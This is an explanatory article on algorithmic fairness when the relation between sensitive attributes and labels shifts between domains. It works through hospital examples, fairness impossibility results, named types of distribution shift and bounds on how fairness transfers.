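# Fairness when the link between sensitive attributes and labels differs between domains

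## Sensitive attributes, labels and domains: the basic terms

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether machine learning models serve some groups of people worse than others. Much of it concerns classifiers, which learn from past cases to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will default. Researchers usually judge a classifier by comparing rates between groups, such as how often it misses a disease in women and in men. These rates depend on the population as well as the classifier. A classifier that passes such a test in one hospital may fail it in another, or in the same hospital five years later, because the disease is common in one group and rare in the other in the new setting.

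The literature describes these problems in terms of three variables and a domain. The features X are the model's inputs, such as an image, blood values or the answers on a form. The sensitive attribute A is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, such as sex, race or age. The label Y is the true outcome that the model tries to predict, with Y=1 for a positive, which in medicine is usually a bad outcome. A domain is a setting with its own distribution of people, features and outcomes, such as a hospital, a state or a year. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, formally define a domain as a joint distribution of X, A and Y. Engineers train a model in one or more source domains and use it in a target domain.

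In a hypothetical example, two hospitals, site 1 and site 2, each have 1,000 patients from group a and 1,000 from group b. At site 1, 300 patients in each group have the disease. At site 2, 500 patients in group a have it, and 200 in group b. A group's base rate, or prevalence, is the share of its members whose label is positive, written P(Y=1 | A=a) for group a. The base rate is therefore 30% for both groups at site 1, while at site 2 it is 50% for group a and 20% for group b.

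A patient's group carries no information about the disease at site 1 but a good deal at site 2. This statistical relation between A and Y is called the dependence. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, it is absent exactly when the groups have equal base rates. Assuming domain-invariant dependence means taking each group's base rate to be the same in every domain, while assuming domain-specific dependence means allowing it to differ between domains, as in the example. Invariant dependence can still be strong, as it would be if every hospital in a country had a base rate of 50% in group a and 20% in group b.

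### Measuring the dependence

The simplest measure is the base-rate difference, P(Y=1 | A=a) − P(Y=1 | A=b), which is 0 at site 1 and 0.30 at site 2. Zhao and colleagues give each domain a dependence score equal to the absolute value of this difference. The score ignores direction, so a hospital with base rates of 20% in group a and 50% in group b would get the same score as site 2, where group a has the higher rate.

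A second measure keeps the sign. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, use Pearson's correlation coefficient, which for two binary variables takes the form

ρ = [P(Y=1, A=a) P(Y=0, A=b) − P(Y=1, A=b) P(Y=0, A=a)] / √[P(Y=1) P(Y=0) P(A=a) P(A=b)].

At site 1, both products in the numerator are 0.15 × 0.35, so ρ = 0. At site 2, ill members of group a make up 25% of all patients, healthy members of group a 25%, ill members of group b 10% and healthy members of group b 40%. The numerator is 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.075 and the denominator is √(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.238, so ρ ≈ 0.31.

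The correlation of 0.31 is close to the base-rate difference of 0.30 partly by chance. Roh and colleagues prove that the two measures are proportional as long as the overall share of positives and the sizes of the groups stay the same. If group a supplied only a tenth of the patients at site 2, and the base rates stayed at 50% and 20%, the base-rate difference would still be 0.30 but the correlation would fall to about 0.21. Two hospitals can therefore have different correlations even if each group has the same base rate at both. They can also have the same correlation but different base rates. At a third hospital with a base rate of 50% in both groups, both measures would be 0, as at site 1, but each group's base rate would be 20 points higher. Domain-invariant dependence in the strict sense (the same base rate for each group in every domain) therefore doesn't imply a constant ρ, or follow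 from one.

### Two ways to write the joint distribution

The chain rule of probability allows one to write the joint distribution of the three variables in more than one order. Two orders matter for fairness:

P(X, A, Y) = P(A) P(Y | A) P(X | Y, A)

P(X, A, Y) = P(A) P(X | A) P(Y | X, A)

Both equations hold for any distribution, so using them requires no assumptions about the data. An assumption is introduced when someone claims that a particular factor stays the same across hospitals.

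The order that ends in P(X | Y, A) suits anti-causal prediction, in which the label causes the features. Suppose that, in both groups and at both sites, the disease leaves a shadow on a chest X-ray in 80% of the people who have it, and 10% of healthy people show a similar shadow for other reasons. Then P(X | Y, A) is fixed, but the base rates can still take any value, and the probability that a patient with a shadow is ill depends on them. At site 1, this probability is 77% in both groups. At site 2, it is 89% in group a and 67% in group b. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this case, in which P(Y | A) changes between source and target while P(X | Y, A) does not. They think it most plausible when people's baseline risk or exposure has changed but the way the disease shows itself has not.

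The other order suits causal prediction, in which the features cause the label. Suppose the hospitals want to predict who will fall ill later, and the feature is a risk factor such as smoking. People with the risk factor have a 60% chance of illness and people without it 10%, again in both groups and at both sites, so P(Y | X, A) is fixed. If 40% of each group smokes at site 1, both base rates are 30%. If 80% of group a and 20% of group b smoke at site 2, the base rates there are 50% and 20%. These four base rates are the same as before, but now P(X | Y, A) changes between sites. Smokers make up 80% of the ill in both groups at site 1, but 96% of the ill in group a and 60% in group b at site 2. Zhao and colleagues' method assumes that P(Y | X, A) is stable across domains. Asiaee and Aryan also aim to handle changing base rates, but they hold P(X | Y, A) fixed instead.

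If the base rates change, the two factors cannot both stay fixed, except in one case. This follows from Bayes' rule. Within a group with base rate p, the odds of illness given the features equal the likelihood ratio P(X | Y=1, A) / P(X | Y=0, A) times the odds p/(1−p). If p changes, then either the likelihood ratio or the odds given the features must also change. The exception is when the features determine the label with certainty, because the odds given the features are then zero or infinite whatever the base rate. Otherwise, if base rates differ between hospitals, at least one of the two stability claims must be false, and the choice of which to keep determines which fairness properties of a trained model can carry over to site 2. Both claims may be false, for example at a hospital with a new scanner and a different mix of patients.

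The words "causal" and "anti-causal" describe only the direction of the arrow between X and Y. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) sorts prediction tasks by that direction, but does not treat group membership as a direct cause of X or Y. In its diagrams, an unobserved factor that affects the features or the outcome is distributed differently across groups. In health data, that factor may be exposure to the social conditions that make people ill.

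### Four notions of fairness

Most classifiers produce a score R between 0 and 1 and then mark a person positive, written Ŷ=1, if the score reaches a threshold. The fairness notions compare Ŷ or R with A and Y. A crude classifier for the X-ray example, which marks every patient with a shadow as positive, illustrates these notions. At site 1, it marks 310 patients in each group as positive, of whom 240 are ill and 70 are healthy.

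Demographic parity holds when the rate of positive predictions is the same in each group: P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b). The definition doesn't use the label. The shadow classifier satisfies it at site 1, where 31% of predictions are positive in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this statistical parity and considers it well suited to hiring or admissions, where a law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

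Equalized odds holds when all groups have the same true positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A), and the same false positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A). At site 1, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in each group. Chouldechova calls this condition error rate balance. Others call it separation, though Pfohl and colleagues reserve that term for the stricter condition that the whole score, not only the thresholded prediction, is independent of A given Y. Equality of opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates.

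Predictive parity conditions on the model's prediction instead of the true label. It holds when, among people the model marks positive, the share who are truly positive is the same in each group: P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=b). This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). At site 1, it is 240 out of 310, or 77%, in both groups.

Calibration within groups holds when, among the members of each group with score s, a share s has a positive label. At site 1, a score of 0.77 for patients with a shadow and 0.09 for the rest would meet this condition, since 60 of the 690 patients without a shadow are ill. Chouldechova's definition of calibration is looser. It requires only that, at any given score, the share of positives be the same in each group, even if that share differs from the score. This looser condition is elsewhere called sufficiency.

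A calibrated score can violate predictive parity once someone applies a threshold, although some authors treat calibration and predictive parity as the same. Suppose that a score is calibrated in both groups. Everyone above the threshold in group b has a score of 0.6, while in group a half of those above it have 0.6 and half have 0.9. The PPV is then 75% in group a and 60% in group b.

### Why the notions conflict when base rates differ

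The shadow classifier meets all four notions at site 1. At site 2, no classifier that marks anyone positive can meet all four. Even one that made no mistakes would mark 50% of group a and 20% of group b positive, which violates demographic parity. Two independent results explain why equal error rates clash with predictive parity and with calibration. Both came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk, which violates equalized odds. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, which is predictive parity.

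Chouldechova showed that both could be right, and that with these data they more or less had to be. In a group with base rate p, the true positives make up a share p(1 − FNR) of everyone, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the size of the negative class, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

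If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different p, their false positive rates must differ. According to the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal FNR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. For the hospitals, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1 at site 1, so there is no conflict there, and a ratio of 4 at site 2.

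*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers calibration within groups together with two balance conditions, which generalize equal error rates: people with a positive label must have the same average score in each group, and so must people with a negative label. A score can satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, u the average score of its positives and v the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = pu + (1−p)v. Balance makes u and v the same for both groups. Unless prediction is perfect (u = 1 and v = 0), this equation has only one solution for p, so both groups must have the same base rate. The groups have equal base rates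 at site 1 but not at site 2.

Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and with equalized odds when base rates differ. A calibrated score at site 2 averages 0.50 in group a and 0.20 in group b, so its distribution differs between the groups, which violates demographic parity. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their rates of positive predictions also differ, unless the classifier is useless because it marks ill and healthy patients positive equally often.

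Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, by algorithm or by human judgment. It also has an approximate form: a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. When base rates differ only slightly, a score can therefore violate the conditions only slightly. Equal base rates guarantee that some score meets all three conditions, but that score may be the uninformative one that gives every patient 0.30. The shadow classifier does better at site 1 because the disease presents in the same way in both groups, which does not follow from the site's equal base rates. A hospital group can therefore write a fairness standard at site 1, meet it in full, and find that no amount of retraining will meet it at site 2.

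### The names of the shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the source and target domains. Researchers have named many kinds, but the names overlap and several have more than one meaning. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines five basic kinds by the part of the distribution that differs, and Zhao and colleagues use the same list. The table adds two names from other papers and applies each name to the move from site 1 to site 2 in the X-ray example.

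| Name | What differs between domains | Site 1 to site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | Yes: shadows in 31% of patients, then 34.5% |
| Label shift | P(Y) | Yes: 30% ill, then 35% |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Yes: 77% of patients with a shadow ill, then 81% |
| Demographic shift | P(A) | No: half and half at both |
| Dependence shift | P(Y given A) while P(A) stays the same, or P(A given Y) while P(Y) stays the same | Yes |
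| Correlation shift | The Pearson correlation of Y and A | Yes: 0, then 0.31 |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of subpopulations, often the combinations of A and Y | Yes: ill members of group a are 15% of patients, then 25% |

A single change, in two base rates, therefore fits six of the seven names. This causes much of the confusion, because many authors use the same names in a narrower sense, in which one thing changes and the rest stays fixed. In the narrow sense, covariate shift means that P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not, which is true of the smoking example but not of the X-ray example. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) marks the narrow sense with the word "exclusive". The difference matters when applying a theorem. For example, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded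 Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much a model can violate demographic parity or equalized odds in a target domain under covariate shift and under label shift. Such bounds hold only for the sense of the terms used to derive them.

Schrouff and colleagues also define these terms using a causal diagram, which changes their meanings. They define a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the features given the causes of the features. In an anti-causal task, where the disease and the patient's demographics shape the image, this is a change in P(X | Y, A), as when different cameras make the same condition look different. They define a label shift as a change in the distribution of Y given its causes. Where A is among those causes, this is the change in P(Y | A) that others call dependence shift. Under these definitions, the move from site 1 to site 2 in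 the X-ray example is only a label shift. They call it a compound shift when several of these mechanisms change together. Their example is a new device that produces different images and also reaches some demographic groups before others.

Classical label shift is narrower still, because it assumes that P(X | Y) stays fixed for the whole population. Asiaee and Aryan instead assume a fixed P(X | Y, A), which they point out allows the base rates of different groups to change separately. In the example, half of the ill patients at site 1 belong to group a, compared with five out of seven at site 2. If the disease looked different on the X-rays of the two groups, the pooled images from ill patients would differ between the sites, and the classical assumption would fail even if P(X | Y, A) stayed fixed.

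Pfohl and colleagues use much of this vocabulary to compare groups within one population rather than to compare domains. They use "label shift across groups" to mean that the groups have different base rates but the disease looks the same in each. It occurs within site 2 but not within site 1. They add outcome shift, where the same features go with different risks in different groups, and presentation shift, where the base rates are equal but the disease looks different across groups.

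The term "subpopulation shift" comes from research on robustness, where the attribute can be something other than a personal trait, such as the background of a photograph. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats every domain as a mixture of the same subpopulations in different proportions. If attribute and label together define the subpopulations, this means that P(X | Y, A) is the same in every domain, as Asiaee and Aryan also assume. The paper divides the shift into four basic types. In three of them, attributes are unevenly represented in training, labels are unevenly represented in training, or some attributes are missing from the training data altogether. In the fourth, spurious correlation, which is the closest to a change in dependence, an attribute is associated with the label in training but not in the test data. By that definition, moving a model from site 2 to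 site 1 involves a spurious correlation, but moving it from site 1 to site 2 does not, because the dependence exists only at site 2. The word "spurious" also implies a judgment that may not fit. A photograph's background has no bearing on which animal stands in front of it, but a higher rate of disease in one group of patients may reflect a real difference in their health.

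## The view that fairness carries over because groups look alike everywhere

One view is that most of these shifts are small. Women who come to hospital with a cough, for example, would be about as likely to have pneumonia in one city as in another, and the disease would look the same on their X-rays. Hospitals would then differ mainly in how many patients of each group they see. If that is right, engineers can train one model, audit it once and use it everywhere.

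The practical case for this view is strongest for small groups. Suppose each hospital has 20 ill patients from some minority, and a model detects 80% of such patients. An audit at a single hospital would estimate this rate with a standard error of about 9 points, so a result of 65% or 95% would not be unusual. Fifty hospitals together have 1,000 such patients, so the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) show in *From Fragile to Certified* how noisy small audits can be. They measured the fairness of one fixed model per dataset on repeated samples of 1,000 people, and the results varied widely. A hospital that corrects its model after a local audit may therefore be responding to chance variation.

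Many places also have no data to audit. *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization* (Pham, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) cites a finding that most US patient data used to train models come from California, Massachusetts and New York, with almost none from the other 47 states. A clinic in one of those 47 states has to assume something about how its patients resemble those elsewhere, and the simplest assumption is that each group is the same in both places.

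### When only the sizes of groups change

The exact assumption is that P(X, Y | A) is the same in both domains, so only P(A) can differ. This is stronger than domain-invariant dependence, which fixes P(Y | A) but lets P(X | Y, A) vary.

Under this assumption, the gaps between groups carry over exactly for all four notions of fairness. Each notion compares quantities computed within each group. The classifier uses X, and perhaps A, so P(X, Y | A=a) determines how often each combination of prediction and label occurs in group a, regardless of the group's size.

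A clinic could have the same base rates as site 2 in the X-ray example (50% and 20%) and the same kinds of X-rays, but 1,800 patients from group a and 200 from group b. At both places, the shadow classifier marks 45% of group a and 24% of group b as positive, and its PPV is 89% in group a and 67% in group b. Only figures for the whole population change. For example, the share of patients it misclassifies rises from 13.5% at site 2 to 14.7% at the clinic, because its error rate is higher in group a. The gap in positive predictions stays at 21 points, so a model that was unfair at site 2 is just as unfair at the clinic. Chen and colleagues prove that disparity stays the same under any measure that compares the groups' distributions of features, labels and predictions and ignores group sizes.

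A harder case is when the subgroups that grow or shrink are not the groups being compared. Suppose a model detects 90% of ill young women, 70% of ill older women and 80% of ill men of any age. If half of the ill women are young, the model detects 80% of ill women and 80% of ill men. At a hospital where three quarters of the ill women are older, it detects 75% of ill women. The detection rates within each age group are unchanged, but the rate for women is now 5 percentage points lower than the rate for men.

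Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, developed Shifty, a family of algorithms for keeping models fair when a population's demographics change. They assume that people within each subgroup stay the same while the proportions of the subgroups change, and that the user can give the new proportions or intervals that contain them. Shifty trains candidate models on the original data and tests whether they would be fair in the new population. It guarantees with high confidence that the fairness constraint holds for any proportions within the intervals. The paper also reports that, given enough training data, the guarantee does not reduce accuracy.

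Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original Shifty code. They confirmed that the fairness guarantee held but could not confirm that Shifty achieved this without losing accuracy. Roh and colleagues compared Shifty with their own method on synthetic data and on the COMPAS records, giving Shifty the exact test distribution. Both methods made a standard fair-training algorithm fairer, but theirs improved fairness more, with similar or higher accuracy. They attribute the difference to their method training a new model on adjusted data, while Shifty chooses among models trained on the original data.

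Another remedy is to make the model fair at every age. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, prove that if a model's error rates are equal across groups at each value of a background factor, they stay equal overall when the proportions of those values change. But their calculation applies the same proportions to both groups. If the ill women at a hospital are older than the ill men, and the model misses disease more often in older people of both sexes, it will still miss disease more often in women.

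### Equal base rates are not enough

Checking that base rates match tests only part of the assumption. Suppose a third hospital has a base rate of 30% in both groups, as site 1 does, but has bought a new X-ray camera that blurs the images of group b. A shadow is now visible in only 60% of the ill patients in group b, rather than 80%, and nothing else differs. The dependence between group and label is zero at both hospitals, but at the third the classifier misses 40% of the ill patients in group b and 20% in group a. It marks 25% of group b as positive, compared with 31% of group a, and its PPV in group b falls from 77% to 72%. The score calibrated at site 1 still assigns a 9% risk to patients without a shadow, but the true risk for those in group b is now 16%.

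An and colleagues tested both kinds of change with computer-generated images of objects. The model had to recognize an object's shape, and color was the sensitive attribute. In one version, the link between shape and color changed completely, with most red objects being cubes in the source domain and capsules in the target domain. A model trained to be fair in the source stayed accurate and fair by equalized odds in the target. In another version, the link stayed the same, but the source contained only small objects and the target only large ones. In that version, the fair model performed poorly in the target on both accuracy and fairness.

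They found a similar failure with photographs of faces. A gender classifier trained to be fair across races on one collection had an average gap in error rates of 2.4 points on that collection and 9.8 points on a second. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 74%. The photographs came from different sources, so this test doesn't separate a change in image style from a change in the people pictured. The tests on computer-generated images do separate the two, and their results suggest that for equalized odds an unfamiliar kind of image can matter more than a changed base rate.

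### Bounding the damage

Few people would claim that groups are exactly alike everywhere. A more defensible version of the view is that they are nearly alike, and that small differences between domains can do only limited harm to fairness. Chen and colleagues make this precise. For each group g, they measure how far P(X, Y | A=g) moves between source and target and assume that this distance is at most some limit B_g. They then ask how large the disparity Δ could be in the worst target domain within those limits. If the worst case never grows faster than L_g per unit of movement in group g, then

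Δ(target) ≤ Δ(source) + Σ_g L_g B_g.

This is a Lipschitz bound, which limits a quantity by limiting its rate of change. If every B_g is zero, the bound reduces to the exact result above. L_g is hard to find, so they consider two special cases.

In the first, which they call covariate shift, P(Y | X, A) stays fixed within each group while the features change. Let β_g be the share of group g that the model marks positive in the source, and let ω_g(x) be the ratio of the target frequency of features x to their source frequency in that group. For demographic parity with two groups, the bound is

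Δ(target) ≤ Δ(source) + Σ_g √(β_g(1−β_g) Var[ω_g]),

where the variance is taken over the source. In the smoking example, 40% of each group smokes at site 1, while 80% of group a and 20% of group b smoke at site 2. A model that marks every smoker positive has no gap at site 1. The formula adds 0.40 for group a and 0.20 for group b, which allows a gap of 60 points at site 2. That is exactly the gap that appears. If smoking had instead risen to 80% in both groups, the formula would have allowed a gap of 80 points when the true gap was zero.

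The bound for equality of opportunity under covariate shift is less direct. Computing it requires first finding the range of possible true positive rates for each group, then taking the largest possible gap between the groups' rates.

In the second case, P(X | Y, A) stays fixed and the base rates change, by at most B_g in group g. Chen and colleagues call this label shift, in the group-specific sense. Equalized odds then carries over, and for demographic parity with two groups

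Δ(target) ≤ Δ(source) + Σ_g B_g |TPR_g − FPR_g|.

For the shadow classifier, the true and false positive rates differ by 0.7 in both groups. The base rates move by 20 and 10 points between site 1 and site 2, so the bound is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 points, which again is the actual gap. At a hospital with a base rate of 50% in both groups, the bound would be 28 points and the actual gap zero. Both formulas use only the size of each group's movement, not its direction, so they are loose when the groups move together. The second formula also implies that the better a classifier separates ill from healthy patients, the more a change in base rates can disturb demographic parity, because TPR − FPR is larger. If the new base rates are known, the gap itself can be calculated with Asiaee and Aryan's formulas.

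Chen and colleagues tested these bounds on about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, from all fifty states between 2014 and 2018. Their models used ten features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the groups were women and men. They first used a statistical test to see what had changed. Between states, the features changed most, especially race, which had a divergence score of 0.255 compared with 0.0001 for income. Within a state over time, income changed most, with a score of 0.1, while every feature scored below 0.01. They therefore applied the covariate-shift bounds to models moved from one state to another, and the label-shift bound to models trained on a state's 2014 data and used in the same state in 2018.

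The results were better over time than across states. Over time, the label-shift bound exceeded the change in the demographic parity gap and was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the bound for demographic parity was useful only for some classifier thresholds, but the bound for equality of opportunity exceeded the actual gap and was tightest for accurate classifiers. Neither assumption held exactly, so the formulas were approximations here rather than guarantees. A hospital that wants such a bound before it uses a model must also decide how much its groups might differ from those in the source, which it can't determine from the source data alone. If features and base rates both change, the two bounds can't be added without further information.

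Without naming a type of shift, Ehyaei and colleagues report the worst disparity over every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance is roughly the smallest average change to people's records that would turn one population into the other. They count any change to a person's sensitive attribute or label as infinitely large, because they trust the recorded values. They prove that every population the audit considers therefore has the same joint distribution of A and Y as the original data, so domain-invariant dependence is built into the certificate. An audit at site 1 could cover a slightly blurrier camera, but no choice of distance would make it cover site 2.

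### What has to look alike for error rates to transfer

Other bounds show which parts of the assumption equalized odds actually needs. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, split each domain into four parts: the positives and the negatives of each group. Their first theorem concerns the gap in false positive rates, which they call equality of opportunity, although others use that name for true positive rates. With probability at least 1−δ, every classifier in a given family satisfies

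Δ(target) ≤ Δ(source) + ½D_a + ½D_b + λ + 8√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m].

In the hospital example, D_a measures how easily classifiers built from the same family could tell group a's healthy patients at the source from those at the target, and D_b does the same for group b. The sample size from each of these four sets of healthy patients is m, and v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. The term λ is the combined error on these sets of the single classifier that does best across both domains. It can be set to zero here because a classifier that calls everyone healthy makes no mistakes on healthy people.

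For equalized odds, the ill patients of each group must also look alike in both domains. The bound then has two more distances, and its factor is 16 instead of 8. λ is small only if a single classifier does well on both ill and healthy patients of both groups in both domains.

These bounds do not include base rates. They depend on whether the ill members of a group resemble the ill members of that group in the other domain, and whether the same is true of the healthy members. Differences count equally whatever the group's size. Ordinary methods for moving a model between domains compare whole populations, so they can overlook a minority that looks different in the target. However, the bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With a VC dimension of 10, samples of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term of the first bound alone is 1.14, but a gap in false positive rates can never exceed 1. Reducing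 that term to 0.1 would take about two million people in each set.

Pham and colleagues consider domain generalization, where a model is trained on several source domains without data from the target. Their model first converts the features X into a representation Z and then predicts from Z. Their bound on the target's equalized-odds gap is the sum of the average gap in the sources, the distance in P(X | Y, A) between the target and the nearest source, and the largest distance in P(Z | Y, A) between any two sources. Training can reduce the first and third terms but not the second, which depends on the unseen target domain.

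They also give sufficient but not necessary conditions for fairness and accuracy to carry over without loss. Both results assume that the target is a mixture of the source domains, as if its patients had been drawn at random from the sources in fixed proportions. The equalized-odds gap is then the same in the target as in every source if P(Z | Y, A) is the same in all sources. The expected error is the same if P(Y) and P(Z | Y) are the same in all sources.

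The mixture condition is narrower than it may sound. Mixtures of sites 1 and 2 have base rates of 30% to 50% in group a and 20% to 30% in group b, but one rate rises as the other falls. A hospital with 50% in group a and 30% in group b is therefore not a mixture, although each rate lies within its range. A hospital with a new camera is not a mixture either.

If accuracy and fairness must both transfer perfectly, the dependence between group and label matters again. The fairness condition alone lets base rates differ between sources. But if P(Y) is the same everywhere and the share of group a among the ill varies, P(Z | Y) can stay constant only if ill patients in both groups have the same distribution of Z. The same is true for healthy patients. So either the dependence is the same in all sources, or the representation must discard whatever distinguishes the groups among people with the same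 label. Pham and colleagues' training method, FATDM, pushes the representation toward both conditions while penalizing errors and unfairness in the sources.

### When the data are a selected sample

All of this assumes that the source data represent the source population. Kallus and Zhou (2018) argue in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that in many common applications the data don't. A bank learns who repays only from the applicants it approved, and the police learn who carries a weapon only from the people they searched. Even if groups were identical in every city, a model corrected for fairness on such data would still be unfair to the people it is used on.

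Suppose that groups a and b each contain 200 applicants who would repay a loan. In group a, 160 have strong credit records and 40 have weak ones, and the bank has approved 80% of both kinds. In group b, 100 have strong records and 100 have weak ones, and the bank has approved 80% of the strong but only 20% of the weak. A new model that approves everyone with a strong record and rejects everyone else looks fair in the bank's data on approved applicants, where it accepts 80% of the good borrowers in each group. Among all applicants who would repay, it accepts 80% in group a and 50% in group b. The data hides this gap because the bank had already rejected most of the group b applicants whom the model wrongly refuses. Pooling the records of fifty banks with the same habits would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

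Kallus and Zhou call this pattern "disparate benefit of the doubt" and prove that under such conditions the remaining unfairness falls on the group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged. This can arise without open prejudice. In their simulated example, the lender approved each applicant with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying. A model adjusted to accept the same share of good borrowers from each group in the approved sample was still unfair to the disadvantaged group among all applicants, whatever share was chosen between 58% and 95%.

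They also studied New York City's stop-and-frisk program, in which police stopped and searched people on suspicion. They trained a model on the stops to predict who was not carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to target 11% of the innocent people stopped in every racial group. For the city's whole population, they estimated that it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. Because nobody searched the people who were never stopped, these estimates depend on the assumption that, within each precinct and race, the people stopped resemble everyone else in the features the model uses, which include the officers' reasons for suspicion.

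Defenders of the view can reply that this is a fault in the sample, not evidence that the groups differ between places. They can also point to a correction from Kallus and Zhou, which weights each person in the data by the inverse of the probability that someone with the same features and group would have been included. In the loan example, approved borrowers from group b get a weight of 1.25 if their records are strong and 5 if they are weak. The 80 strong borrowers then count as 100, as do the 20 weak ones, and the model's true positive rate comes out at the correct 50%. The weights need to be right only up to a constant factor within each group, because the rate is computed separately for each group.

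The correction works if, among people with the same features and group, inclusion was unrelated to the outcome. It fails if loan officers acted on impressions they never recorded, or if the safest applicants took better offers elsewhere. It also requires the features and groups of the people left out, which Kallus and Zhou say are rarely available. A shared audit would need this information from every place whose records were selected differently. Weighting also can't account for the kinds of people the old policy never let in. If the bank had refused every applicant in group b with a weak record, it would have to start lending to some of them to find out how many repay.

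## The view that error rates carry over when base rates change

Weighting can correct a biased sample, but it can't give two hospitals the same share of ill patients. Some researchers therefore drop the assumption that groups are alike everywhere. They assume only that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed and let base rates vary freely, as in the X-ray example. If this holds, the result of checking a model for equalized odds at one hospital applies at others, however the dependence between group and disease changes.

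In *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, Biswas and Mukherjee (2020) assumed that error rates carry over when base rates change, and used the COMPAS records as one example. Among defendants screened in 2013, 33% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 64% and 71% in 2014. The base rate for white defendants nearly doubled in a year, and the difference between the groups fell from 16 points to 7.

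### Why the assumption suits anti-causal prediction

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a simple test of causal direction, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Suppose a model has to recognize melanoma from photographs of skin. If the label is a biopsy result, editing the photograph would not change it. The cancer causes the look of the lesion, so the task is anti-causal. If the label for the same photographs is instead a dermatologist's grade of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", given by eye, an edit could change it, so the image causes the label and the task is causal.

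With the biopsy label, there is reason to expect P(X | Y, A) to be stable, because sunnier weather or an older population changes how many people have melanoma but not how a given melanoma looks. That reason doesn't apply to the dermatologist's grade. There, the rule dermatologists use to grade what they see, P(Y | X), might stay fixed instead.

The assumption also holds for some non-biological differences. Castro and colleagues show that if a hospital admits people, or a study recruits them, based only on the label, P(X | Y) is the same in the sample as in the population. A specialist clinic may have a base rate of 60% because doctors send it their positive cases. The jump in the COMPAS figures may also be due more to which records were included than to how people behaved. If inclusion depended only on race and reoffending, P(X | Y, A) would stay the same. But predicting reoffending isn't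 clearly anti-causal, since a defendant's criminal history comes before the new offense and can't be an effect of it.

Castro and colleagues name two changes that break the assumption in anti-causal tasks. In an acquisition shift, a different scanner or protocol alters the images. In a manifestation shift, the disease itself shows differently in the body, and they see no way to correct for this without strong assumptions about the difference. A manifestation shift can easily accompany a change in base rates. For example, site 2 might find more disease in group a because it screens that group, and screening can also change the true positive rate by finding disease earlier. Suppose 200 of the 500 ill patients in group a there have early disease, which leaves a shadow only half the time. A model that detects the 100 early cases with a shadow and 80% of the other 300 patients detects 68% of the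 ill in group a, compared with 80% in group b.

### What stays fixed and what moves

Suppose for now that the assumption holds exactly. For each group, a fixed classifier marks people positive if their features fall in some set S_a, which may differ between groups if the thresholds do. The group's error rates are then determined by

TPR_a = P(X in S_a | Y=1, A=a) and FPR_a = P(X in S_a | Y=0, A=a).

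Both quantities depend only on P(X | Y, A), so they are the same in every domain. A 12-point gap between the groups' rates at the source is still 12 points at the target, and if the rates are equal at the source, equalized odds carries over. Asiaee and Aryan prove this for any score and any thresholds, so each group's whole ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, carries over too. The guarantee no longer holds if engineers at the new hospital retrain the model or reset its thresholds, because S_a then changes.

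The other notions of fairness depend on base rates. A group's acceptance rate, meaning the share of its members whom the model marks positive, combines true positives and false positives. With base rate p_a it is

acceptance_a = p_a × TPR_a + (1 − p_a) × FPR_a.

The positive predictive value then follows from Bayes' rule:

PPV_a = p_a × TPR_a / [p_a × TPR_a + (1 − p_a) × FPR_a].

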